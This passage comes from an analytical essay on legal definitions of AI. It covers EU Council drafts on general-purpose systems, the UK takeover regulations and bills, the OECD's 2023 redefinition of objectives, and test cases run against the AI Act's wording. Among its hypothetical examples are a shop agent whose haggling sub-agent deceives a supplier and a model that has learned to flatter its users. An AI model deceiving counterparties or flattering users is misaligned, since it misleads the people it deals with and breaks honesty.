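Slovenia held the Council presidency when critics raised the problem. Its compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Selling or using one would not by itself trigger any duty. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), described them as systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation, question answering and image recognition.

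Under a new Article 52a, anyone who used a general-purpose system for a purpose covered by the Act, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become its provider. The teacher, or perhaps the school, would therefore be the provider of a system built on somebody else's language model. The clause assigned responsibility clearly, but to the least capable party. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the change as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. Strictly, a system came back within the Act once somebody gave it a covered purpose, but its original developer could stay outside.

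France reversed this in May 2022. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and put duties on the developer of any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. The developer would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, accuracy and security, and most of those on instructions for users. It would also have to help companies that built high-risk products on its system. The French text left out the requirements for logging and human oversight, perhaps because these depend more on how a customer sets up the system.

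All the borrowed requirements referred to an intended purpose, which a general-purpose system lacked. The Council of the EU text solved this by saying that "intended purpose" should be read as "possible use" in a high-risk setting. This closed the gap that had left out the teacher's model, but it made the requirements very hard to apply. Under the old wording, a provider only had to test its system as far as the intended purpose required. Under the new wording, it would have to test the same model for marking essays, choosing job applicants and examining asylum claims, so there was no longer much of a limit on testing.

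A developer could also avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected developers to do this in their terms of use. The French drafters had seen the risk, so the exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that detected statistically significant misuse also had to act against it. Regulators were left to decide how strictly to read these conditions. A strict reading would deny the exemption to almost any popular chat assistant, because its developer would almost certainly know that teachers might use it for high-risk tasks such as marking essays, while a generous reading would accept a sentence in the terms of use. The draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies, although a badly marked essay harms a pupil just as much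 when the model comes from a small company.

The Czech presidency finished the Council's version, called the general approach, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It kept the good-faith exemption and the principle that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the requirements would not apply directly. After a consultation and an impact assessment, the Commission would specify how they applied in an implementing act, a type of detailed measure it adopts with the involvement of national governments. According to the explanation for ministers, governments would "keep the final say". Because the general approach did not yet require any tests, it avoided the impossible ones in the French text.

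Ambassadors from the member states agreed on this text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December, according to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Governments had by then spent a year redrafting rules for general-purpose systems, so the usual story that ChatGPT took European lawmakers by surprise is only partly true.

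### Who should have the duties?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and others had already warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that the proposal did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories. The institute describes its part in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, published by Tech Policy Press.

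Civil society groups and researchers who wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems argued that many faults lie in the model itself, where only the developer can fix them. If a model gives lower marks to essays by non-native English speakers, every school that uses it will have the same problem, and no school can retrain the model. Lenhart and colleagues report that supporters of strong regulation similarly argued that developers know the most about how a model was trained and what harm it could do.

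Industry groups that wanted to leave these systems out replied that a developer can't foresee what its customers will do. A school, for example, chooses the marking scheme, the pupils and how closely a teacher checks the results. On this view, making the developer answer for all of that would either stop it from selling a general product or make it pay for precautions that most customers don't need. Lenhart and colleagues accept much of this and add that a developer might have to train and tune a separate model for each high-risk setting it could predict, so the product would no longer be general-purpose. In a statement of 30 November, BusinessEurope (2022), a confederation of employers' organisations, praised the Council's decisions on the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems but remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction.

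Both sides were right about the facts, since only the developer can fix the model and only the school can see how it is used in the classroom. Their claims conflict only if one party has to take on all the high-risk duties, an arrangement the draft had made for products with one manufacturer and one purpose. The French text's duty to cooperate began to divide those duties. For instance, a developer could test for bias against non-native speakers and publish the results, and a school could then decide whether to use the model for marking and how carefully to check it.

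Even a good division would have needed a reason to regulate a model before anyone knew how it would be used. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) observe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose system is hard to place in the Act's risk categories because, by definition, it isn't limited to a specific purpose. The final Act avoided this problem by creating separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

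### Why the list of techniques went too

The Council also abandoned Annex I, for reasons that had little to do with general-purpose models. The main complaint was that the list covered too much ordinary software, particularly under its heading for statistics. Boine and Rolnick describe a simple regression that predicts students' weight from their height by fitting a line to twenty points, which a person can do by hand or in a spreadsheet. As software, it uses a statistical approach and may well be AI under the Commission's draft. ITIF, an American technology think tank, objected more broadly in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023). It argued that only machine-learning systems whose workings people can't interpret raised new concerns, and that the Act reached far beyond them.

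A list of techniques can also go out of date, so the Commission had wanted the power to amend it. The general approach deleted the annex and that power. It put "machine learning" and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" into the definition itself, explained them in recitals, and allowed implementing acts to specify the techniques further.

The Council of the EU presented this as a narrower definition, but the new recitals undid part of the narrowing. They list logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning, which brings back much of the deleted heading. A different sentence probably excluded more software by providing that a system which only carries out rules defined by people is not AI. This exclusion fits slightly awkwardly with expert systems, which the recitals count as AI even though human experts usually write their knowledge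 base. They are presumably included because they draw conclusions that nobody wrote down.

A language model would have qualified under every version of the definition. The original list included both deep learning and reinforcement learning.

### The objectives clause compared with intended purpose

The Council changed the words about objectives as well.

| Text | Words about objectives | Techniques |
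|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Listed in Annex I |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 (recital) | "infer the way to achieve a given set of human-defined objectives" | Annex I, used for learning, reasoning or modelling |
| General approach, December 2022 | "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" | Two families named in the definition |

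The new verb was meant to separate AI from traditional software, which follows steps a programmer has already worked out. It also moved the definition closer to the textbook's goal-based agent, because the Council's version required a system to work out how to achieve an objective, while the Commission's had only required it to produce outputs for one.

The Council's general approach dropped "human-defined" from the definition, but a recital still referred to "final objectives given to them by humans". Recitals aren't binding, though a court may use them when the law's meaning is in doubt. The word "final" helps the definition cover agents, since it suggests that people need to supply only the end goal. If a shop owner asks an agent to make a profit, the agent can decide to look for a cheaper supplier and still count as AI. The word helps less with a general-purpose model that nobody has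 yet given a task.

If "human-defined objectives" were read narrowly, as goals fixed in advance, a chat assistant might have fallen outside the Act completely, including its bans. That would have done more harm than anything else in the draft, but there is little sign that the drafters read the clause that way. The Slovenian, French and Czech texts all describe a general-purpose system as a kind of "AI system", and the Slovenian presidency would have had little reason to add a special clause exempting such systems from the Act's duties if it thought the definition already excluded them. No court ever had to interpret the draft, so the narrow reading remained hypothetical.

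The term "intended purpose" caused more trouble than "human-defined". A system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk, what its provider had to test, and which data were good enough, so none of these could be settled for a model sold for no particular use. Each presidency had to write special rules to get around this, and each either gave the developer or the school duties it could not sensibly carry out or postponed the decision. Deleting "human-defined" changed nothing for the teacher, because the model counted as AI either way and it was still undecided who had to make sure it marked the essays fairly.

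## The United Kingdom: "a specific objective" in law, and a policy definition without one, 2021 to 2026

The United Kingdom had a binding definition of AI in force by January 2022, while EU governments were still redrafting theirs. The UK definition, which appears in rules about company takeovers, requires "a specific objective". A year later the government published a policy definition that doesn't mention objectives.

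### A definition for takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, and if necessary block, acquisitions that may threaten national security. In 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, the buyer has to notify the government and wait for approval. If it completes the deal without approval, the deal is void. The UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) regulations list the activities that trigger this duty. They define AI as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to do three things "with a view to achieving a specific objective":

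- perceive environments through data;
- interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", such as reasoning, communication or planning;
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

The purchase of a company requires notification only if the company researches AI, as defined here, or makes products that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The law firm Shoosmiths' guide *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* reports that ministers had narrowed the definition of AI to these three applications by July 2021, but the final regulations put the three purposes in a separate paragraph from the definition. A system can therefore be AI under the regulations even if the sale of its maker doesn't need approval.

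### What "specific" adds

Unlike the OECD's 2019 text, the British definition doesn't require people to define the objective, so a goal that an agent chose for itself could count. It does require "a specific objective". The singular probably doesn't matter, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 singular words in legislation normally include the plural. "Specific" is harder to interpret, because it could mean an objective that somebody can identify or a narrow task as opposed to general competence.

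The spam filter has a specific objective on either reading. The chat assistant has one on the first reading once the manager asks it to rank applicants, but it may have none on the second, because its developer trained it for many tasks. The shop agent is harder to classify, because its profit target is easy to identify but pursuing it can involve almost anything a business does.

A chat assistant could count as using AI under this definition even if it has no specific objective itself. The definition's opening words refer to technology that *enables* training for a specific objective, and the methods used to build the assistant can also produce a spam filter. This argument is stronger as a reading of the text than as policy, because it leaves the word "specific" with very little effect.

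The notification duty gives a different result for the same three systems. The spam filter's maker may well be the most likely to need approval, because a filter that blocks fraudulent links protects users from cyber threats. The chat assistant's developer has a good case that the duty doesn't apply, unless it also develops the model for something like finding software flaws. The duty probably doesn't apply to the shop agent's developer either. But if the agent writes a program to follow suspected shoplifters on the shop's cameras, the shop might be developing AI to track people, even though its owner never chose that purpose.

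A narrow reading would do less damage here than in a general AI statute, because ministers can examine an acquisition in any part of the economy, whether or not the buyer had to report it. Some evidence also suggests that companies don't rely on that reading. The UK government's consultation *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) describes notifications that ministers received about businesses that merely licensed other companies' AI. Businesses had complained that the definition was too broad. However, these notifications don't settle what "specific" means, because a cautious lawyer will report a doubtful deal rather than risk it being void.

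### The review drops "specific"

The consultation proposed a new definition close to the wording the OECD adopted in 2023, and a new test for which companies the duty covers.

| | Regulations of 2021 | Draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | "a specific objective" | "an explicit or implicit objective" |
| Outputs | Recommendations, predictions or decisions | Also "digital content" and similar outputs |
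| Comparison with people | Approximates cognitive abilities | None |
| Companies covered | Those working on AI for one of three purposes | Mainly those that develop AI products unavailable to consumers, create or improve AI systems, or test them for certain risks |

The new definition would remove most of the doubt about whether the chat assistant is covered. It includes outputs such as poems as well as shortlists, and it no longer depends on whether the objective is narrow. Yet the UK government expected the revised AI rules to produce between one and ten fewer notifications a year. The duty to notify could shrink despite the wider definition because the government had also rewritten the list of activities.

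The UK government's response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), also mostly concerns activities. Some respondents feared that routine business changes would still need approval, and some suggested a threshold based on computing power. Ministers agreed to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude the use of licensed systems. They announced no change to the proposed definition.

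Ministers promised to bring amending regulations to Parliament later in 2026. On 28 September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, still described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. The review's replacement for "a specific objective" was therefore not yet law.

### Adaptivity and autonomy

For its wider AI policy, the government avoided a fixed definition. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) proposed to describe the core characteristics of AI and let each regulator work out a more detailed definition for its own sector. It rejected the EU's approach as too blunt for the many ways people use AI. It also rejected having no boundaries at all, because that would leave businesses uncertain.

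The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a system learns from data, once or continually, and can develop abilities its programmers didn't plan. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. The department chose these characteristics because adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system produced a result, and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for it.

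This approach has no special difficulty with general-purpose models, because it doesn't require anyone to identify a model's objective. The department also argued that rigid definitions quickly become outdated, and that it didn't need one because it was not creating blanket rules for particular technologies. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, which Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a legal guide, lists as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge decisions.

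The obvious objection is that two characteristics don't tell a company whether it is covered, because both are matters of degree and the white paper set no minimum for either. The shop agent clearly has both. The chat assistant is adaptive, but its autonomy is debatable when a manager reads its shortlist and makes the final choice. It is also unclear how to classify a system that learned its rules from data but only gives advice.

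A defender of the white paper can answer that it didn't matter whether the tool counted as AI, because the manager has to obey discrimination law whether a chat assistant, a spreadsheet or a colleague ranked the applicants. That answer holds as long as the policy creates no duties of its own. If a law required every company that uses AI to appoint an officer or keep a register, the company would need to know whether its tool counted as AI.

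### Lord Holmes adds a sentence

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a law of that kind in November 2023. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill was a private member's bill, which a member of either house of Parliament can introduce without government sponsorship. It would have created an AI Authority and required businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to designate a responsible officer. Anyone training AI would have had to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used.

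Lord Holmes took the wording of his definition, including "a specific objective", from the 2021 regulations. It had the advantage of already being in British law, but he left out the three purposes that limited its effect. A company can meet the definition in the takeover rules and still have nothing to report, whereas meeting it under his bill would have been enough to require an officer. A dispute over the meaning of "specific" would therefore have mattered far more under the bill.

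He then added that AI "includes generative AI", which he described as deep or large language models that can generate text and other content based on their training data. Drafters sometimes use "includes" to confirm something the main clause already covers, in case a reader doubts it, and sometimes to add something the main clause would miss. Lawyers can read his addition either way.

The main clause has two possible gaps. It lists the same three outputs as the OECD's 2019 text, so it is equally unclear whether poems count as outputs. It also requires a specific objective, which a general-purpose model may lack. The added sentence addresses both gaps because it identifies generative AI by the kind of model and what the model produces, without referring to a goal.

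The addition seems to be a clarification, which suggests that the main clause was unclear. A drafter who was confident that "a specific objective" covered ChatGPT would have had less reason to mention language models a few lines later. But the addition doesn't prove that the clause excluded them, and the phrase "technology enabling" suggests that it didn't. The doubt about outputs is probably more serious than the doubt about objectives, because a user's prompt can supply an objective, but a poem written in response is still not a decision.

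The sentence is also likely to become outdated because it names a technology. The shop agent is covered if it runs on a language model. A general-purpose robot whose model produces movements instead of text would be covered only if it met the main clause, which would reopen the argument about "specific". The same might be true of an image generator, depending on whether "deep" refers to any deep-learning model or only to language models.

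### The trade unions start from the decision

In April 2024, the Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British trade unions, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It was a model for lawmakers and had no formal status in Parliament. Its main duties would have fallen on employers that used AI for "high-risk" decisions, those with legal or similarly significant effects on workers or job applicants. Employers would have had to assess the risks and consult workers, and people affected by a decision could have asked for an explanation and a human review.

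This suits the hiring case well because choosing whom to interview is a significant decision, whatever the developer built the assistant to do. The employer's duties therefore don't depend on finding a specific objective or an intended purpose. The draft bill still needed a definition of AI, but the definition mattered far less than in Lord Holmes's bill.

Like the EU's Slovenian text, though, the draft bill left responsibility for faults in the model itself with a party that can't fix them. As an employment law, it also wouldn't help a supplier the shop agent had deceived.

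### The position in December 2026

The wording "a specific objective" appears to be still in force in the 2021 takeover regulations. The white paper's two characteristics remain policy and are not legally binding. Lord Holmes's first bill passed the Lords but lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in May 2024, before the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but the second version has also lapsed, because a new session began in 2026 and private members' bills in the Lords don't carry over between sessions.

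The government has not published an AI bill of its own, although the King's Speech of 2024, which sets out planned legislation, signalled rules for the most powerful models. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country has no legislative framework for such models and recommended, among other measures, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The report also observed that these models "serve many purposes, rather than solely perform a specific task", a description that fits poorly with the UK's legal definition of AI, which requires a specific objective.

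Ministers prefer to seek international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned in remarks to the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

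The government has one pending bill that may apply to AI developers, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covers essential services such as energy and health, along with some of their suppliers. The prime minister promised on 30 November to pass it (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). In October, ministers proposed an amendment on AI. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. She says the bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre relies on its model.

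Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had already proposed an amendment with the stated aim of finding out whether the bill's definition of a "relevant digital service" included large language models and AI agents. The amendment, published in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* papers, would add "an AI product or service" to that definition.

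## The OECD drops "human-defined" and the EU follows, 2023 to 2024

The phrase "explicit or implicit objective" in the British draft of 2025 comes from a definition that the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023. Member governments adopted it ahead of the five-year review of the 2019 recommendation. According to the OECD, they wanted it to reflect generative AI and to stay close to the rules that the EU and Japan were preparing. Under the new wording, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and it does so "for explicit or implicit objectives", which no longer have to be "human-defined".

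### The changes one by one

The OECD justified the new words about objectives by citing a scientific consensus that developers don't always write a system's objectives into it. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, and implicit if the developer programs only rules that serve it or if the system can learn new objectives. The OECD gives the example of a self-driving car whose program contains the traffic rules but not their purpose, which is to protect lives. Another is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

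The verb also changed, from "make" to "infer". The OECD illustrates this with a program that labels objects in photographs by passing the pixels through a neural network, in effect a very long formula. In this sense, the system infers whenever it runs. A few months later, the OECD added that the phrase also refers to the building phase, in which a developer derives a model from data. Ordinary software that applies a hand-written formula arguably infers in the first sense, since it computes an output from an input, but nobody derived its formula from data.

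The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, which settles the doubt about whether a birthday poem counts. It considers content to be, technically, a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in its view the word only clarifies what the 2019 text already covered. A smaller edit moved the word "can", changing outputs "influencing" an environment to outputs that "can influence" it. A shortlist of job applicants therefore counts even if the manager never opens it.

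The last addition was "adaptiveness after deployment". Some systems keep changing in use, as when speech-recognition software adjusts to its owner's voice, so the results of safety tests done before release may no longer hold. Under the definition, though, adaptiveness varies between systems, and a system that never changes after release still counts as AI.

### Between Paris and Brussels

The European Parliament's negotiators agreed on the new wording about objectives before the OECD adopted it. *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023), a news item from the law firm Akin Gump, reported on 7 March 2023 that their definition included "explicit or implicit objectives". Most of the text closely followed the OECD's definition, as the firm said, but the OECD version then in force still required "human-defined" objectives.

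The phrase may have reached both the OECD and the Parliament through Stuart Russell, the co-author of the textbook. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) names him as the expert behind the OECD's revision. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) explains implicit objectives with an example from a 2021 position paper on the AI Act by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In the example, a self-driving car has the explicit objective of getting from A to B and the implicit objectives of not killing pedestrians, hitting other cars or breaking traffic laws on the way. This is very close to the OECD's example. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and the Parliament's negotiators may have seen an early OECD draft instead.

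The full European Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. It deleted the Commission's list of techniques, as the Council had, but didn't require a system to infer anything. It also removed "content" from the outputs and explained in a recital that content is a form of prediction.

The OECD's November definition therefore combined elements that had already appeared in three EU texts. The Commission had listed "content" in 2021, the Council had required in 2022 that a system "infers how" to achieve its objectives, and the Parliament had written "explicit or implicit". According to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*, the OECD expected the EU to adopt the new definition in its own law. EU negotiators did so in their December deal on the AI Act.

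| Text | Objectives | How outputs come about | "Content" as an output | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | The system can "generate" them | Only through a recital | Absent |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | The system "infers" how to generate them | Yes | Systems vary |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The system "infers" how to generate them | Yes | The system "may exhibit" it |

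The final wording of Article 3(1), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* page, differs from the OECD's mainly on autonomy. The AI Act covers a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped almost the same phrase because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy goes up and down. The EU kept the phrase and applied it to a singular "system", which makes that misreading easier.

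The Parliament's version of Recital 12 of the Act explained that systems can follow "explicit human-defined objectives" or implicit ones. The final version, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, refers to "explicit defined objectives", an odd phrase apparently left by deleting "human". It keeps a more useful sentence from the Parliament's text, which explains that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The essay-marking model can therefore have objectives, and so count as AI, although its developer never intended it for schools.

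The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the OECD's definition almost unchanged in its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Several American states have also adopted versions of the wording. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Christine Custis's entry on the OECD's 2019 definition wrongly lists the final AI Act among the laws that use it. The Commission's 2021 draft followed the 2019 wording, but the Act follows the 2023 wording.

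### Four kinds of objective

Neither the OECD's definition nor the Act defines "objective". The OECD (2024) came closest in its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system*, published in March 2024. It distinguishes four kinds, which can overlap:

1. *Stated by the developer.* The developer encodes the objective directly, for example as a mathematical function. Simple classifiers and game-playing programs have objectives of this kind.
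2. *Implicit in rules.* A driving system may contain the rule that it must stop at a red light. The aims of obeying the law and avoiding accidents appear nowhere in the program, although its designer had them in mind.
3. *Implicit in training data.* The system learns to emulate its data, and the objective comes with them. The OECD puts large language models here.
4. *Not fully known in advance.* The system learns what people want by interacting with them, as when a recommender gradually works out a user's tastes.

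The third kind is puzzling at first because language models have a written training formula, just as spam filters do. A spam filter's objective is explicit because its developer wrote down a formula for its errors, and a language model's developer writes down the penalty for assigning a low probability to the next word. The OECD says this training loss doesn't express the human aims behind the data. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the training text is recipes or blackmail letters, yet the two finished models would tend to do very different things. The implicit objective that the OECD attributes to a language model is therefore different from its training objective, and is probably close to the goal the model pursues in practice.

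A current chat assistant fits all four descriptions. Its developer first trained it to imitate text, which is the OECD's example of the third kind. Training with verifiable rewards belongs to the first, where the OECD lists reinforcement learning systems. A company's standing instructions not to discuss medicine resemble the rules of the second, and feedback from people fits the fourth. This overlap doesn't affect whether the assistant counts as AI, because one objective of any kind is enough, but it makes the four kinds little help in predicting what a particular assistant will do.

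The memorandum also states that prompts can supplement the objectives set at the design stage. The manager who asks for a shortlist therefore adds an objective to a system that already had some. This works better than the generous reading of the 2019 definition because it no longer matters whether a request typed into a finished product belongs to "a given set" of objectives.

The fourth kind is close to Russell's proposal for machines that learn human preferences while operating. Read narrowly, the 2019 wording might not have covered such machines, but the OECD now gives them their own category.

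### Should people have stayed in the definition?

The main argument for the change is that nobody chose many of the objectives AI systems pursue. Custis doubts that people will always define the objectives of agents, and thinks the words "explicit or implicit" capture this. In a binding law, this affects what a regulator has to prove. To cover a second agent that haggles for the shop agent under the 2019 wording, a regulator might have to trace its instructions back to the shop's owner. The new wording removes this step. Similarly, if a model has learned to flatter its users, nobody has to prove that the developer wanted it to.

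In the same handbook, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell calls the revisions "striking and problematic" and asks what an implicit objective is. She points out that in machine learning, an objective function is a mathematical expression that a developer generally writes out explicitly, and that it differs from a person's high-level goal. She suggests that an implicit objective might be one that a system sets for itself while pursuing a goal that a person gave it. For example, a machine asked to make a sandwich might set itself the objectives of getting out the bread and cutting it. But she isn't sure that this is what the OECD meant.

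It was only a small part of what the OECD meant. The OECD accepts that systems can develop implicit sub-objectives, but its main examples of implicit objectives are the purposes behind rules and the patterns in training data. Mitchell wrote in 2026, two years after the memorandum came out. If a specialist can read the definition differently from the OECD, a judge who has only the text of a statute may do so too.

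Mitchell also objects that people have disappeared from the definition. She wanted it to be more human-centred, for example by mentioning that common systems learn from data that people created. She argues that it presents AI as existing apart from its makers, and that this feeds hype. Trincado Castán reports a related complaint by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who considered the Parliament's wording a mistake because it allows for science-fiction scenarios in which machines have their own goals.

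The OECD replies that objective-setting can always be traced to a human who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. This is true, and it means there is always someone to question about a system, but it doesn't show that this person defined the system's objective in any ordinary sense of "defined". A person can start a process without choosing the goal that results or even finding out what it is. The OECD concedes in the same explanation that an engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". If starting the process were enough to define the objective, there would have been no reason to delete "human-defined".

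Mitchell's criticism is stronger as a point about public understanding than as one about legal responsibility, which never depended on the phrase "human-defined". Deleting the phrase removed a reminder that people define these systems' objectives. The memorandum partly restores that reminder, but only for people who read it.

Her doubts about "infers" may matter more in practice. Outside computer science, the word suggests reasoning or judgement, so she fears that it encourages people to believe machines think. She also thinks it excludes some well-known AI, such as the early rule-based chatbot ELIZA and the chess computer Deep Blue. Yet she thinks it covers a traditional weather forecast, which applies equations from physics to measurements of temperature and pressure. The OECD disagrees about Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, but its good moves came largely from reasoning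 about how the game might continue. Recital 12 of the AI Act supports the OECD's view, because it includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge. It probably excludes the forecast if people wrote all the equations, since it rules out systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons".

### Looking for AI without an objective

A broader meaning of "objective" excludes fewer systems. The clause would narrow the scope of the AI Act only if some machine could infer how to generate outputs without having an explicit or implicit objective. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) sorts systems into five levels by how strongly data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs, and these levels are a good place to look for such a machine.

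| Level | What the data do | Example | Where an objective can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people write the whole procedure | A fixed set of rules | In the purpose of the rules |
| 1 | Fill in the numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | In the error that the fitting reduces |
| 2 | Choose between options that people listed | Automatic selection of variables | In the standard for choosing |
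| 3 | Build the structure itself | Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods | In the splitting rule or the labelled examples |
| 4 | Also determine how the system represents its inputs | Language models | In the training data and the rewards |

The levels and examples are Poretschkin's, and the last column applies the OECD's four kinds of objective to them. The nearest-neighbour method is the hardest to classify. In its simplest form, the program stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label of the examples most like it. There is hardly any training, so there is no error to reduce during it. But if the examples are messages that people labelled as junk or genuine, the aim of labelling new messages in the same way is implicit in the data, just as the aim of sounding like a person is implicit in a language model's data.

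More unusual systems aren't much better examples of AI without an objective. One is a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory, with no score to maximise. An observer could still say that the rules contain an implicit objective of making copies. Another is an untrained neural network filled with random numbers. It turns inputs into outputs, so it infers in the minimal sense of the OECD's first explanation, and it has no data or instructions from which to read an objective. This network comes closest to being excluded for lack of an objective, but it has no use, and anyone who found one would give it a purpose. It also fails the AI Act's test of inference, whether or not it has an objective, because nobody derived it from data or encoded any knowledge in it.

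The search fails because anything that infers in the Act's sense will have an objective in the OECD's sense. Data never determine a model by themselves, so a developer who derives a model from data needs a standard for choosing among the possible models. Either that standard or the pattern in the data can count as an objective. Systems that reason from encoded knowledge also need something to work out, such as a diagnosis or a good chess move. The clause can't separate AI from ordinary software either, since a pocket calculator has the implicit objective of getting sums right.

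The Parliament's text of June 2023 included the objectives clause but not the word "infers". Trincado Castán found it unclear whether that definition could separate simple software from AI. Only the autonomy element might have done so, and autonomy is itself hard to define. The final Act added inference, which recital 12 calls a "key characteristic" of AI systems. Poretschkin, following the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, considers inference the decisive element because conventional software may meet all the others.

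Two systems with the same objective can therefore differ in whether they count as AI under the Act. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) uses the example of software that decides asylum cases. The software is AI under the Act if it infers how to decide them, but not if it applies a set of rules that people defined. Both versions do the same task, and a wrong decision has the same effect on an asylum seeker.

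Credit scoring is a closer case. Poretschkin shows a scorecard that deducts 4 points from applicants with a low monthly income and 29 from those who have paid late at least twice. If a bank employee wrote the table from experience, the system would fall outside the Act. If a regression produced the points from past loans, the system may fall inside it, but whether regression involves enough inference is still disputed, even after the Commission's guidelines on the definition. Both tables are meant to predict who will repay, so that objective doesn't help settle the dispute.

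*How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper by CEDPO, a European confederation of data protection officers, treats every element of the definition except adaptiveness as essential. It describes objectives as the internal goals that determine how a system operates, and says that a developer may define them through an optimisation function or the system may derive them from patterns it has learned. This view is compatible with the argument above, because an element can be essential and still exclude nothing that the other elements would let in, just as "machine-based" is essential although nobody expects it to decide a case.

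A better defence is that the clause guides interpretation even if it excludes nothing. Earlier drafts of the Act referred to "human-defined objectives", so a company whose agent had picked its own goals might have argued that the agent was not AI. The words "or implicit" rule out that argument. If the drafters had deleted the whole clause, a court would probably have reached the same result, but a lawyer could still have claimed that any normal AI system has a stated goal. The clause also supports recital 12's distinction between a system's objectives and the purpose its provider sells it for, which keeps whether the Act covers a system separate from which duties apply.

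These benefits are real but modest for words in the central definition of a law. The words also create a risk, because lawyers may argue that a phrase that excludes nothing must have been meant to exclude something. "Implicit" is broad enough that such an argument should fail, but a regulator might still have to spend time and money defeating it.

### The three test cases under the new wording

The spam filter is still easy to classify. Its developer stated the objective, and the filter learned from labelled messages how to sort new ones. If the developer had instead written a single rule that blocks every message containing the word "lottery", the objective would be the same, but the filter would not be AI under the AI Act, because people alone defined its rule.

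Under the new wording, the chat assistant meets the definition without a generous reading. It has objectives from its training before the manager opens it, and its output counts whether it is a poem or a shortlist. The underlying model has implicit objectives too, but it is not an AI *system* until somebody builds one around it. The manager's position is unchanged, because whether the assistant becomes high-risk when it ranks applicants still depends on its intended purpose, which recital 12 distinguishes from its objectives.

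The change matters most for the shop agent. Its profit target is explicit, and its decisions to look for a cheaper supplier or raise the price of umbrellas serve objectives that it developed along the way. The second agent, which haggles on its behalf, also qualifies. Either profit or just a healthy figure in the ledger would count as the shop agent's objective. However, the OECD deliberately left out liability, so a supplier deceived by the haggling agent would have to rely on other rules.

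## Definitions by generality and computing power, 2023 to 2026

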